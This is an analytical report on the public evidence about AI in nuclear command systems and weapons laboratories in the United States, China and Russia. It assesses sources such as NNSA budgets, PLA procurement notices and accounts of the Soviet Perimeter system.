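The most direct public description of AI already in use in the US system comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which held an unclassified workshop on 27 February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. The workshop report states that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programs with hand-written rules, in several parts of its nuclear forces, including software that combines data from multiple command centres for early warning. It also states that the government is "likely exploring" machine learning, and that it is unclear whether generative AI is under consideration.

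The Federation of American Scientists states whether US nuclear command and control uses older kinds of software and what that software does. It only guesses about machine learning and gives no such information about language models. Its report doesn't identify the participant who supplied the information about current systems or the basis for it. The information is probably right, because it agrees with other descriptions of US warning systems and people from the executive branch attended.

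The participants also saw little danger in using AI for maintenance, but more in using it for planning, targeting and decision support, where the stakes are higher and there is little real data to check a model against. Surprisingly, the report lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses. A training tape once made US warning screens show a Soviet attack, so that label is hard to accept for software that judges whether an attack is under way, though it may be fair for a program that only converts several data streams into one format.

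Participants discussed the usual argument for AI, that faster analysis would give the president longer to think. Suppose a warning leaves 15 minutes and officers need 6 to assess it. If AI assessed it in 2, the president would have 13 minutes instead of 9. But the president could lose the extra 4 minutes if advisers, seeing a quick and confident answer, pressed for a quick decision. The report notes that leaders can gain time without AI, for instance by changing doctrine, and that nobody has properly compared the options.

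The report, published in June 2025, states that there is "no existing government guidance to manage or constrain" the integration of AI into NC3. This seems to contradict section 1638, which Congress had enacted six months earlier. The participants probably wanted something an engineer could use, and elsewhere the report refers more carefully to the lack of any known agreed guidance or metrics. Section 1638 provides no metrics, so it would not help an official decide whether a model's false-alarm rate was acceptable. The Pentagon may have detailed rules in classified directives, which an unclassified workshop could not have discussed.

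Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, are more confident and expect that the integration of modern machine learning with NC3 "will only grow with time". Their colleagues judged in 2025 that integration was highly likely to be under way already. Both are informed judgements, but neither identifies a specific learned model in a specific NC3 system. The institute sent staff to the 2026 symposium to discuss its continuing research on the subject, and *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) calls the findings "emerging".

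The table shows how far each item answers the four questions.

| Evidence | Does it exist? | What does it do? | What authority does it have? | How well does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (2024) | – | – | Sets a general limit | – |
| Senate committee draft (2026) | – | – | Would ban AI launch decisions | Would require tests and failure records |
| Minuteman request (2026) | Wanted | Organises maintenance data | – | – |
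| Missile-threat request (2026) | Wanted | Identifies threats | – | – |
| Cotton's testimony (2025) | Intended | Speeds up decisions | Subordinate to humans | – |
| Cotton's remarks (2024) | In development | Supports leaders' decisions | "Human-led" | – |
| Correll's speech (2026) | Under way, place unstated | – | – | – |
| FAS workshop (2025) | Rule-based software in use | Combines warning data | – | – |

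The last column is nearly empty. Officials have said that AI will make decisions faster or better, but none of these sources contains a measured error rate for any system.

### "No evidence" and "racing"

Two articles published a year apart in *Arms Control Today* seem to conflict on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. In September 2025 Shanahan, the former JAIC director, wrote that there was "no evidence" of any nuclear-armed state, including the United States, planning to put AI "directly" into its NC3 systems or formal decision-making procedures. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, who heads the association that publishes the magazine, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing to integrate AI tools" into conventional systems and nuclear command and control.

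The rest of Shanahan's article makes it unlikely that three governments had changed course within a year, as those two sentences alone might suggest. He considered it "all but certain" that AI would enter nuclear-adjacent systems, and expected it to reach NC3 itself within a decade. He quoted Cotton's promise to use AI to accelerate decisions, as a good example of a leader affirming human control, so he evidently did not regard it as a plan to put AI "directly" into NC3.

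Much of the disagreement comes from the word "directly". Shanahan's sentence covers AI inside the formal command system or its official procedures. Kimball's covers decision support, meaning "AI tools" that process information faster to give commanders a decision advantage. A program that summarised intelligence for STRATCOM's staff would probably count for Kimball but not for Shanahan. The two may also differ on what AI is. If it includes hand-written rules, "no evidence" would be plainly wrong, because the FAS workshop had reported AI in early warning three months before Shanahan wrote, so Shanahan must have meant something newer.

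One way to separate definitions from evidence is to change one and hold the other still. The table does this for the United States.

| | Evidence public by September 2025 | Evidence public by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow meaning:** machine learning inside formal NC3 or decision procedures | Signs of intent, no identified system | A few more signs of intent, no identified system |
| **Broad meaning:** any AI, including rule-based software and decision support | Yes | Yes |

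The answer changes between the rows but hardly at all between the columns, so most of the gap comes from differences in definitions, at least for the United States.

The new evidence from 2026 weakly supports Kimball's view. In January Hegseth ordered every combatant command, apparently including STRATCOM, to choose at least three AI projects. The Minuteman request and Correll's speech followed in August. None of the three puts a learned model in the warning or launch chain. Other specialists writing that year did not describe a race. In June Scharre and Depp thought nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" to other military uses of AI. In November, two months after Kimball's editorial, Agahi was still writing about what AI "could" do to help handle warning data.

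Kimball gives no source for the sentence about racing. Part of it is easy to support, because the Pentagon openly says it wants AI in its conventional forces as fast as possible. The claims about nuclear command, China and Russia each need separate evidence. "Racing" is also a claim about speed, and checking it would require knowing when at least two of the countries started and how far they have come.

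Shanahan's claim that there is "no evidence" that any state intends to do this is also too strong, even in the narrow sense. Eleven months before it appeared, Breaking Defense had reported that STRATCOM's commander wanted AI and machine learning to be part of the NC3 update. The reporter's paraphrase may not be exact, but it is some evidence of intent. It would have been easier to defend the claim that there is no public proof that any state has done this.

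The rest of the gap comes from things neither of them can see. Shanahan retired in 2020 and Kimball works for a private organisation, so neither would normally have access to current classified programmes. Both articles could read as they do now if the Space Force had put a learned model into the ground software for its new warning satellites, or if engineers had tried such a model and rejected it because it couldn't pass NC3 certification.

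The age of the equipment is a reason to doubt that a race is under way in the core of the US system. Participants in the FAS workshop thought much of it was not modern enough to support AI in operations, and Sierra Nevada's contract for the new command aircraft runs until 2036. However, the Pentagon is now deciding what the replacements must do, and Correll told the symposium that these choices would serve the country for 50 to 70 years. The requirements would be the best evidence of whether the United States intends to put machine learning into NC3, but the Pentagon does not publish them in detail.

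## AI at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The US government is most open about AI for nuclear weapons at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US warheads. The NNSA publishes what it spends on AI for this work, and its laboratories name individual projects and sometimes the engineers who run them. None of these projects appears on the Pentagon's lists of AI priorities.

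About 60,000 people work at the NNSA's laboratories, factories and other sites, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which requests $27.4 billion for weapons work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of a warhead, and Sandia engineers most of the rest.

### Warheads without explosive tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, but the laboratories must still tell the president and Congress every year whether the warheads are safe and would work. They rely on records of old tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and computer simulation. At Los Alamos, for example, large X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode.

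Detailed simulations take a long time, so engineers can use machine learning to train a *surrogate model*, a fast program that learns to predict what the full simulation would calculate. In a hypothetical example, one full run takes 10 hours of computer time, and engineers want to know how a component behaves in 100,000 combinations of age, temperature and small manufacturing flaws. Running them all would take a million hours. Instead, they run 2,000 combinations, which takes 20,000 hours, and train the surrogate on the results. It estimates the rest in minutes. The engineers then spend another 1,000 hours running the full simulation on the 100 combinations that look worst, bringing the total to about 2 per cent of the time needed to run them all. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on security uses of the technology, describes surrogates as "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations.

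The last step catches some of the surrogate's own errors, but not those it shares with the simulation. If the simulation is wrong about how old plutonium behaves, the surrogate will reproduce the mistake, and only an experiment or an old test record can reveal it.

Other uses relate more directly to production. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes an AI assistant that will check the digital definition of a part for missing parameters and formatting errors before they delay production. The project would also link each part's records, from requirements through production and testing. Catherine Appleby, one of the engineers, said this would help with "surveillance", which here means inspecting warheads from the stockpile. If inspectors found a crack in one part, they could look up which other warheads contained parts from the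 same batch.

Manufacturing has become more important to the NNSA. In April 2026 its head, Brandon Williams, told a House subcommittee that it would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026) sets Los Alamos a goal of at least 100 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, by the end of 2028.

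### What the NNSA spends on AI

The programme that runs the weapons simulations published a strategy for AI in March 2024. The NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024) concerns the use of AI in "high-security and high-consequence environments". The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the sums, in millions of dollars:

| AI and machine learning at the NNSA | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (request) |
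|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Total | 175.6 | 282.6 | 224.7 |

Nobody outside government can draw up such a table for NC3. The 2027 request would give AI about 0.6 per cent of the weapons budget and appears to cut AI funding by a quarter from 2026. But a 2025 tax and spending law separately gave the NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", and the table does not separate this money from regular spending. If the 2026 figure includes it, regular spending that year was only about $105 million and the 2027 request is a large increase.

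The weapons funding pays for pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security, which enter their second year in fiscal 2027. The department expects to move several of them into "early production use". In software, "production" usually means everyday operation, but at the NNSA it could also mean making warheads.

Sandia Lab News lists nine funded projects that Sandia leads or has joined. Some titles describe the work, such as one on using neural networks to test "lithium primaries", presumably non-rechargeable batteries. Readers can't tell from the title "Horizon shield" what that project involves.

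The broadest official claim came in October 2025 from David Beck, a nominee for a senior NNSA post. In written answers to senators reported by The Washington Times (2025), Beck said the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise every type of warhead in the stockpile. His statement shows how widespread the work is but not how much any warhead depends on it, since even a program that corrects the formatting of a parts file would count.

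### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that they would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* quotes the stated nuclear purpose as "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". *OpenAI And Los Alamos Lab Will Use AI For Nuclear Weapon Security* (Hale, 2025) reports that the partners also listed many civilian aims, including treating disease and protecting the power grid. Los Alamos said Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share it.

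By 28 August 2025 the machine had moved and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gave more concrete purposes than before, naming "studying plutonium aging" and guardrails against biological threats, along with other unspecified national security research.

"Plutonium ageing" is a more informative description than "reducing the risk of nuclear war", which could describe almost anything a weapons laboratory does. Radioactive decay slowly damages plutonium, and the laboratories need to know how long a pit will last. The answer affects how many new pits the country needs, and the NNSA wants $4.9 billion for making pits in fiscal 2027 alone. A language model that helped researchers interpret ageing data could therefore influence a very expensive decision without having any role in ordering a launch. The August announcement gives no example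 of a question the model has answered, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has had any such influence.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order called for a shared platform that would combine federal scientific data with AI and automated research. It also required the department to identify at least 20 challenges for AI in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The American Institute of Physics does not list nuclear weapons among these fields in its account of the order.

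The NNSA nevertheless responded within a week. It asked companies for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security*. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency wanted AI to streamline nuclear weapons development, among other things.

In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven on nuclear weapons and national security. That seems to be one too few. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* groups seven such challenges at the end, but an eighth, on materials for "strategic deterrence", is earlier in the list among the civilian science. Five of the eight concern the American arsenal:

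| Challenge | What the AI would do | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Invent and test ways to purify plutonium, then pass the best to scientists | Days instead of months |
| Historical data | Turn paper records, photographs and drawings from old tests into data for simulations | A tenth of the manual cataloguing |
| Experiments | Schedule experiments and steer them as they run | Fewer costly physical tests |
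| Design and production | Link design laboratories and factories through a shared digital model | New weapons in "a fraction" of the usual time and cost |
| Safety paperwork | Draft safety analyses and work plans | Over 50 per cent less planning and documentation time |

So far these are only targets. The project on historical data may matter most to the others, because explosive tests are the one kind of evidence the laboratories cannot currently produce more of. Herbert Lin told Scientific American there was "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody had found.

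The other three challenges concern nuclear emergencies, the spread of nuclear materials, and tracing the origin of a bomb or its ingredients. Two of them are closer to a decision about nuclear use than anything in the table, although all three sound defensive. For emergencies, the department wants a system that combines sensor readings, simulations and intelligence to give "real-time decision support", and it refers to "embedding AI into critical decision loops". It also calls for humans to approve the system's actions.

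The tracing project would use AI to infer where nuclear material came from, so that misuse of the material leads to "decisive American retribution". If a smuggled bomb destroyed a city, the president would need to know who had made it before deciding whether to retaliate. The president would have more time than in a missile attack, but a confident wrong answer could be just as dangerous. Lin warned that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth".

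It is hard to say how much of the Genesis money goes to weapons, because it also supports civilian science. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million to start building the platform, and it wants $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new office that would fund Genesis and several AI supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that the laboratory leads ten first-phase projects, in areas such as fusion energy, biology and Earth systems. A much smaller sum clearly belongs to the weapons agency. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* describes a $10 million trial with Amazon's cloud company to validate core AI concepts.

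### Why the laboratories are more open

The NNSA's AI spending is visible partly because the agency belongs to a largely civilian department. The Department of Energy reports AI spending for all its offices in one table, which lists warhead work a page after geothermal energy. An agency that wanted its AI budget left out of the table would need a reason.

The laboratories also employ thousands of scientists, who expect to publish. The weapons simulation programme issues a public newsletter, the NNSA's *ASC Quarterly Highlights* (2025), and has released a yearly work plan, the *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024). Some openness helps with recruitment. Williams told Congress that the NNSA struggles to hire and keep staff because of "intense competition from the private sector", and an article about three young engineers who won funding for their own AI project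 helps to attract applicants.

The laboratories' openness about this work probably has a strategic reason as well. Green and Long expect states to reveal abilities that opponents would find hard to counter, and Russia can do little about a faster simulation of an American warhead. The United States may also benefit if rivals believe its untested warheads still work.

But the laboratories are much more open about general methods and purposes than about results. Warhead designs are Restricted Data regardless of how scientists produce them. Los Alamos, Livermore and the Department of Energy's headquarters did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment on Genesis.

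AI may soon influence what becomes public. The Sandia engineers are also developing a tool that flags sensitive information in design files before they go to the classification office and then to suppliers. The tool will not replace the normal review, but if it flags too much, it could make the laboratories more secretive without anyone deciding that they should be.

### What disappears on a classified network

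Outsiders could learn less about the work done on Venado after it moved off an open network. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease and the power grid, and scientists elsewhere could read about such work. After the move, Los Alamos described the new work mainly by topic. Outsiders know that o3 was running on Venado in August 2025 and that plutonium ageing was one use. They don't know which data the researchers gave it, how often it was wrong, or whether any of its output has contributed to the yearly judgement on the warheads. They also can't tell from the announcement which model, if any, has replaced o3.

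OpenAI, which supplies the models, may not know much more than outside observers about how they perform in weapons work. It describes a collaboration in which researchers test its models on problems from their own fields and return structured feedback. The researchers presumably cannot share classified questions or the model's answers to them, so OpenAI may never learn of the failures that matter most for weapons work.

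Outsiders will probably be able to see less of this work as the NNSA builds classified cloud networks, which let staff at different sites use the same data and software. The agency's chief information officer, James Wolff, expected to have services from three cloud providers on a classified network within a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA Eyes Human-Machine Teaming to Boost Mission Efficiency*. In April 2026 Williams reported "recent deployments" of classified and unclassified platforms that each use several clouds. This may be the same project, but Williams did not say how many providers were involved or which AI models would run there. The testimony includes a request for $935 million for information technology and cybersecurity in fiscal 2027, which covers far more than AI.

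### AI companies as sources

Companies that sell AI to the government disclose some of this work themselves, as OpenAI did with Venado. Anthropic itself announced that it was building a tool with the NNSA to detect when an AI model gives out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*. Such announcements are good evidence that a project exists, but a company has little reason to mention one that failed.

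Usage policies are another source of information, because they indicate what a company expects customers to ask for. In early 2026 Anthropic barred the US military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, as Fortune (2026) reported. The restrictions did not list nuclear command separately. The Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed so it could use Claude for any lawful purpose.

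During the resulting dispute, the Pentagon's Emil Michael asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei a question about a nuclear attack, and reports of it differ. Semafor reported it first. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and says Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack.

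Three days later, a Washington Post article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), gave a slightly different version. It placed the discussion in January and described the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

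Anthropic called the claims about Amodei's answer "patently false", and a spokesman told Semafor that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Klare's account, in which Amodei reportedly did not object to nuclear operations, is closer to Anthropic's version than to the Pentagon's. But both sides were in a contract dispute when they spoke to reporters, and no recording or transcript has settled the matter. The different dates and missiles could mean there were two conversations, or that somebody misremembered one.

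Michael later confirmed part of the background on the record. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he traced the dispute to a debate about AI in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. The Pentagon has therefore probably at least considered advanced commercial AI for missile defence. None of these reports states that Claude was already doing such work, or that anyone had proposed letting it decide on a nuclear launch. A senior defence official told the Post that there was "no policy under consideration" to let AI make that decision.

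Outsiders learned more about actual military use from the dispute than from the contract announcements. Anthropic said the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. At the end of February 2026 the government said it would remove the company from Pentagon supply chains, DW reported. By then, officials said, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording for unclassified work, and xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. A supplier that has agreed to every lawful use has less to dispute publicly, so outsiders may learn less from the next contract.

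## How outsiders study China and Russia

CNA, a US research organisation, compiled a table of how the United States, China and Russia use AI in nuclear operations. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) cites an author's visit to an early-warning radar on Cape Cod as a source on American missile warning. It cites no such visit for China or Russia, and neither country is known to publish anything like the NNSA's figures for AI spending.

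Outsiders also have different kinds of evidence on the two countries. The Chinese military publishes thousands of requests to companies but says very little about its nuclear forces, so researchers have to work out what many small documents show together. Russia's leaders talk freely about new nuclear weapons, but outsiders see little of the paperwork behind them and have to judge how far to believe a few large claims.

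### Chinese procurement notices

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise publicly for suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have based several studies on these advertisements. The newest, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

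The researchers selected the requests from a larger collection using keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them into English. They checked some of the translations by hand, read a large subset of the requests, and returned to the Chinese text for their analysis. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including data collection and any hardware that might support AI.

The PLA wanted software to combine data from different sensors, track ships, detect submarines, predict political unrest from news and social media, and make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for a major weapons system. They think many of the requests were for prototypes, because most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away.

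The study describes no requests for nuclear forces or missile warning, but such requests may exist. It did not count requests by task, because many were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. It also left most requests about robotics, satellites and computer chips for later studies.

Some requests are indirectly relevant to nuclear weapons, though. Several were for AI that could recognise submarines from sonar data. Probasco and colleagues connect these with a possible war over Taiwan, but the United States also keeps nuclear missiles on submarines, and better detection could eventually threaten those submarines too. Other requests were for algorithms that would let satellites in low orbits observe satellites in higher ones. The main US missile-warning satellites are in high orbits, as are those that carry nuclear orders. The requests that Probasco and colleagues describe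 mention neither kind, and being able to observe a satellite does not mean being able to attack it.

Such a collection is likely to contain few nuclear requests, because the PLA published these notices largely to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. It would probably give work on a missile-warning network to an established state-owned contractor and keep the request secret.

*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), draws on 66,207 PLA procurement records from April to November 2020. About a quarter were marked confidential or secret, so outsiders could see that they existed but learned little else. Just over half of the notices that set out a requirement were classified, compared with about 12 per cent of those announcing a contract. The PLA and its suppliers seem to guard information about what the PLA needs more closely than information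 about what it has bought.

Fedasiuk and colleagues found that 343 of roughly 18,000 public equipment contracts (1.9 per cent) were related to AI. They sorted these into seven areas: autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, training, command and control, and target recognition. Nuclear forces and missile warning are not among the seven, although a contract for either could fall under command and control.

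The older study counted contracts, while the newer one counted requests, which are more numerous and don't always lead to a purchase. The difference between their totals, about 43 items a month and at least 375, therefore probably overstates the growth of Chinese military AI. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* is easier to compare with the older study because it counted notices of contract awards. It found 2,857 from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month. That is still nearly three times the rate of 2020, but some of the increase may come from a different definition of AI or a more complete collection.

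A request also doesn't show that anyone delivered the product. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters reviewed two years of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers but could not establish whether anyone had filled the order (Taipei Times, 2025). Some of the other material in its review came from a white paper in which a company promoted its own service. Patents have a similar weakness, since an inventor can patent a method that no army ever uses.

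### Chinese research papers and official documents

Research papers deal more directly with nuclear weapons than the procurement notices do, though many of them are about American weapons. In August 2018, two months after Reuters reported the secret US missile-finding programme, two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Saalman (2026) summarises their argument in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The scholars wrote that AI did not need to find every launcher to be dangerous, because making retaliation less credible was enough. They suggested that a threatened country could attack or deceive the enemy's sensors.

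This is good evidence of what some Chinese experts feared but much weaker evidence of what China was building, although the PLA had an obvious reason to take that fear seriously.

Other papers come from military institutions. Researchers linked to the engineering university of the PLA Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, developed a way to adapt a model trained on satellite images from one sensor or region to images from another, without anyone having to label the new images. Models often fail on the new images without such adaptation. McDonnell and colleagues cite this paper in judging that China is "almost certainly" exploring AI to find mobile targets for conventional and nuclear forces. The method would be useful for that, but it would be equally useful for mapping crops, and the Rocket Force also has many conventional missiles.

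Saalman cites a 2022 newspaper report that China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on AI to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. This is probably the closest public evidence of Chinese research on AI for missile warning. The report does not show that any warning centre uses the software.

Official documents add little. China's 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only in connection with the security of nuclear power. A November 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning, command and control" among the capabilities China wants for its nuclear forces, but discusses military AI only in general terms.

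The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military is more detailed. Probasco and colleagues use it to explain the PLA's plan to find and strike weak points in an enemy's military systems with the help of AI. The Pentagon can draw on secret intelligence that academics never see. But readers can't check that intelligence, and the Pentagon has an interest in how threatening China looks to Congress, which sets its budget.

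### Less access to Chinese sources

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Partly for that reason, and partly because the documents are sensitive, they quote the requests without citing them individually and invite readers to contact them with questions. Readers therefore can't simply check a translation against the original.

Academic work has also become harder to access. In March 2023 CNKI, China's largest database of academic publications, told foreign universities that from April it would suspend their access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. It cited rules on sending data abroad. Dissertations are useful to outside researchers because they often describe methods in more detail than journal articles do.

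Even sources that researchers have used can disappear. McDonnell and colleagues cite an article on Chinese naval data through a copy in Google's web cache, a service Google has since closed.

Lost access also makes trends harder to interpret. If researchers find half as many notices next year, the PLA may have lost interest in AI, or it may have moved the notices to a site that foreigners can't open. Researchers who save copies can tell whether old notices have been removed, but they can't tell what the PLA has stopped publishing.

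### Perimeter

Russia's best-known automated nuclear system is Soviet. Perimeter, the "dead hand" that Shanahan did not want the United States to copy, went into service in 1985 to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the Soviet leaders. According to the most detailed accounts, it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. It was otherwise dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
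3. If they found any, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, it waited.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deeply buried bunker.
5. If the officers decided to act, they launched special rockets that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The popular picture of a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself is probably wrong. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, said designers had considered a fully automatic version but the Soviet leadership rejected it. Other accounts are less clear about the officers' role, and McDonnell and colleagues write that questions remain about how the system functions.

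Outsiders learned about Perimeter mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed and some of the people who had worked on it began to talk. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, interviewed several of them and described the system in the *New York Times* in October 1993. Yarynich published a book on nuclear command in 2003. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. His statement is good evidence that a system of that name still existed, but it gives no technical details. The available details come mostly from people who knew the system in the 1980s, and Russia may have changed it since. China has had no comparable period of openness.

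The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter an attack. Yarynich said it also served to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true.

Perimeter is automated but does not use machine learning. Engineers chose the conditions in advance, and the system checked whether they were met. It could not have learned them from examples, because no country has ever been through a large nuclear attack. McDonnell and colleagues list Perimeter in their table as "classic AI" that combines sensor data, because their definition of AI includes programs with hand-written rules.

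They treat another old Russian system, Signal-A, in the same way. It lets commanders change a missile's target remotely. Each launcher stores several flight plans, the launch order contains the number of one of them, and the missile selects that plan within 10 to 15 seconds. Selecting a stored plan by number is not what most people now mean by AI.

### Newer Russian claims

Russian officials have also described newer work. In 2021 the state news agency TASS reported plans to upgrade the radars that warn of missile attack, and McDonnell and colleagues infer from this that Russia is very likely trying to add AI to the radars. The entry on military AI in the defence ministry's online dictionary for the Strategic Missile Forces mentions decision support and onboard control systems for weapons. Russia is therefore more open than China about wanting AI in missile warning. Neither source gives an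 error rate, and the dictionary entry may describe what AI can do in general rather than what the missile forces are doing.

Russian military writers are often cautious about AI. They worry that an enemy could attack through an AI system or that design errors could damage Russia's own forces, and they insist that humans stay involved in nuclear decisions. Like the Tsinghua scholars writing about China, they also worry that American AI will make their country's mobile missiles easier to track.

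### Reading boasts: the Poseidon torpedo

Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Russia says it can cross an ocean and strike a coast. It became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a page about it during a report on a meeting with President Putin. The Kremlin said that showing the page was a mistake. Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018, along with several other weapons, and announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

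These claims are easier to judge one at a time. Russia's conversion of a huge submarine, the *Belgorod*, to carry the Poseidon torpedo is good evidence that the Poseidon programme exists. Few governments would spend years on a submarine to support a bluff, whereas an animation for a speech costs almost nothing.

The claim that Poseidon uses AI is much less certain. Radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so a torpedo deep below the surface can't receive steering instructions for most of its journey. It has to navigate by itself, which is why writers often call it "autonomous". But this doesn't require machine learning. A torpedo can measure its own movements, compare the seabed with a stored map and follow fixed rules. Torpedoes have homed in on ships without human help since the Second World War. Machine learning might help Poseidon to avoid obstacles or defences, and McDonnell and colleagues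 rate it almost certain that Russia is pursuing AI to guide its new nuclear weapons. They are more cautious in their note, which cites "reporting suggesting" that these weapons rely on "AI/autonomy" and doesn't distinguish between the two.

Even without AI, an autonomous torpedo may be hard for leaders to control after launch. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. Leaders might agree to a ceasefire in that time and have no reliable way to recall it. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but its flight lasts about half an hour.

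A state's boasts about its weapons deserve the least trust when they concern performance. Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo as proof that American missile defences could not protect the United States. For that purpose, Washington only has to believe that the torpedo might work. Outside observers can sometimes see the submarine, the port and preparations for a test, but they cannot determine whether the torpedo would find a harbour across an ocean.

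### What the expert assessments rest on

Few outsiders can read the Chinese and Russian sources, so most depend on a handful of expert assessments. The one by McDonnell and colleagues is especially useful because it includes a table that gives a probability for each use of AI, with an explanatory note. The State Department commissioned the assessment, and the authors searched in English, Russian and Mandarin. It appeared in April 2023, but they completed the table in 2022, so the table is now about four years old.

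"Almost certainly" in the table means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and a "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. These are some of the entries, with the evidence in the notes:

| Use of AI | Rating | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| China: missile warning | Roughly even chance of pursuing | No credible Chinese evidence; Chinese articles on US spending; weaknesses that China has admitted |
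| China: accuracy of hypersonic weapons | Almost certainly pursuing | A 2018 paper by Saalman |
| Russia: modelling for strategic warning | Almost certainly implemented | A 2020 news article; CNA's 2021 study of Russian AI |
| Russia: warning radars | Very likely pursuing | The TASS report |
| Russia: Perimeter | Very likely implemented, as classic AI | A US intelligence report; a 2004 book; CNA's 2021 study |

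McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that the entry on Chinese missile warning is almost entirely inference. They found no credible Chinese source showing that China was pursuing AI for this purpose. They reasoned that the PLA wants AI everywhere, that it knows its warning systems are weak, and that Chinese writers pay close attention to American spending in this area. The argument is sensible, but a rating of "roughly even chance" is close to saying that they don't know. Anyone who repeats the rating without the note is presenting a lack of evidence as a finding.

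The Russian ratings look firmer than they are because several share the same sources. In five entries, on planning, intelligence, shared displays, strategic warning and leaders' decisions, CNA judges that Russia has "almost certainly" implemented AI at its National Defence Management Centre in Moscow. All five rely on the same article from the news agency Regnum and an earlier CNA study. If the five judgements were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of all five being wrong would be 0.05^5, or about one in three million. But a mistake in the article would probably make all five wrong, so the chance is nearer one in twenty.

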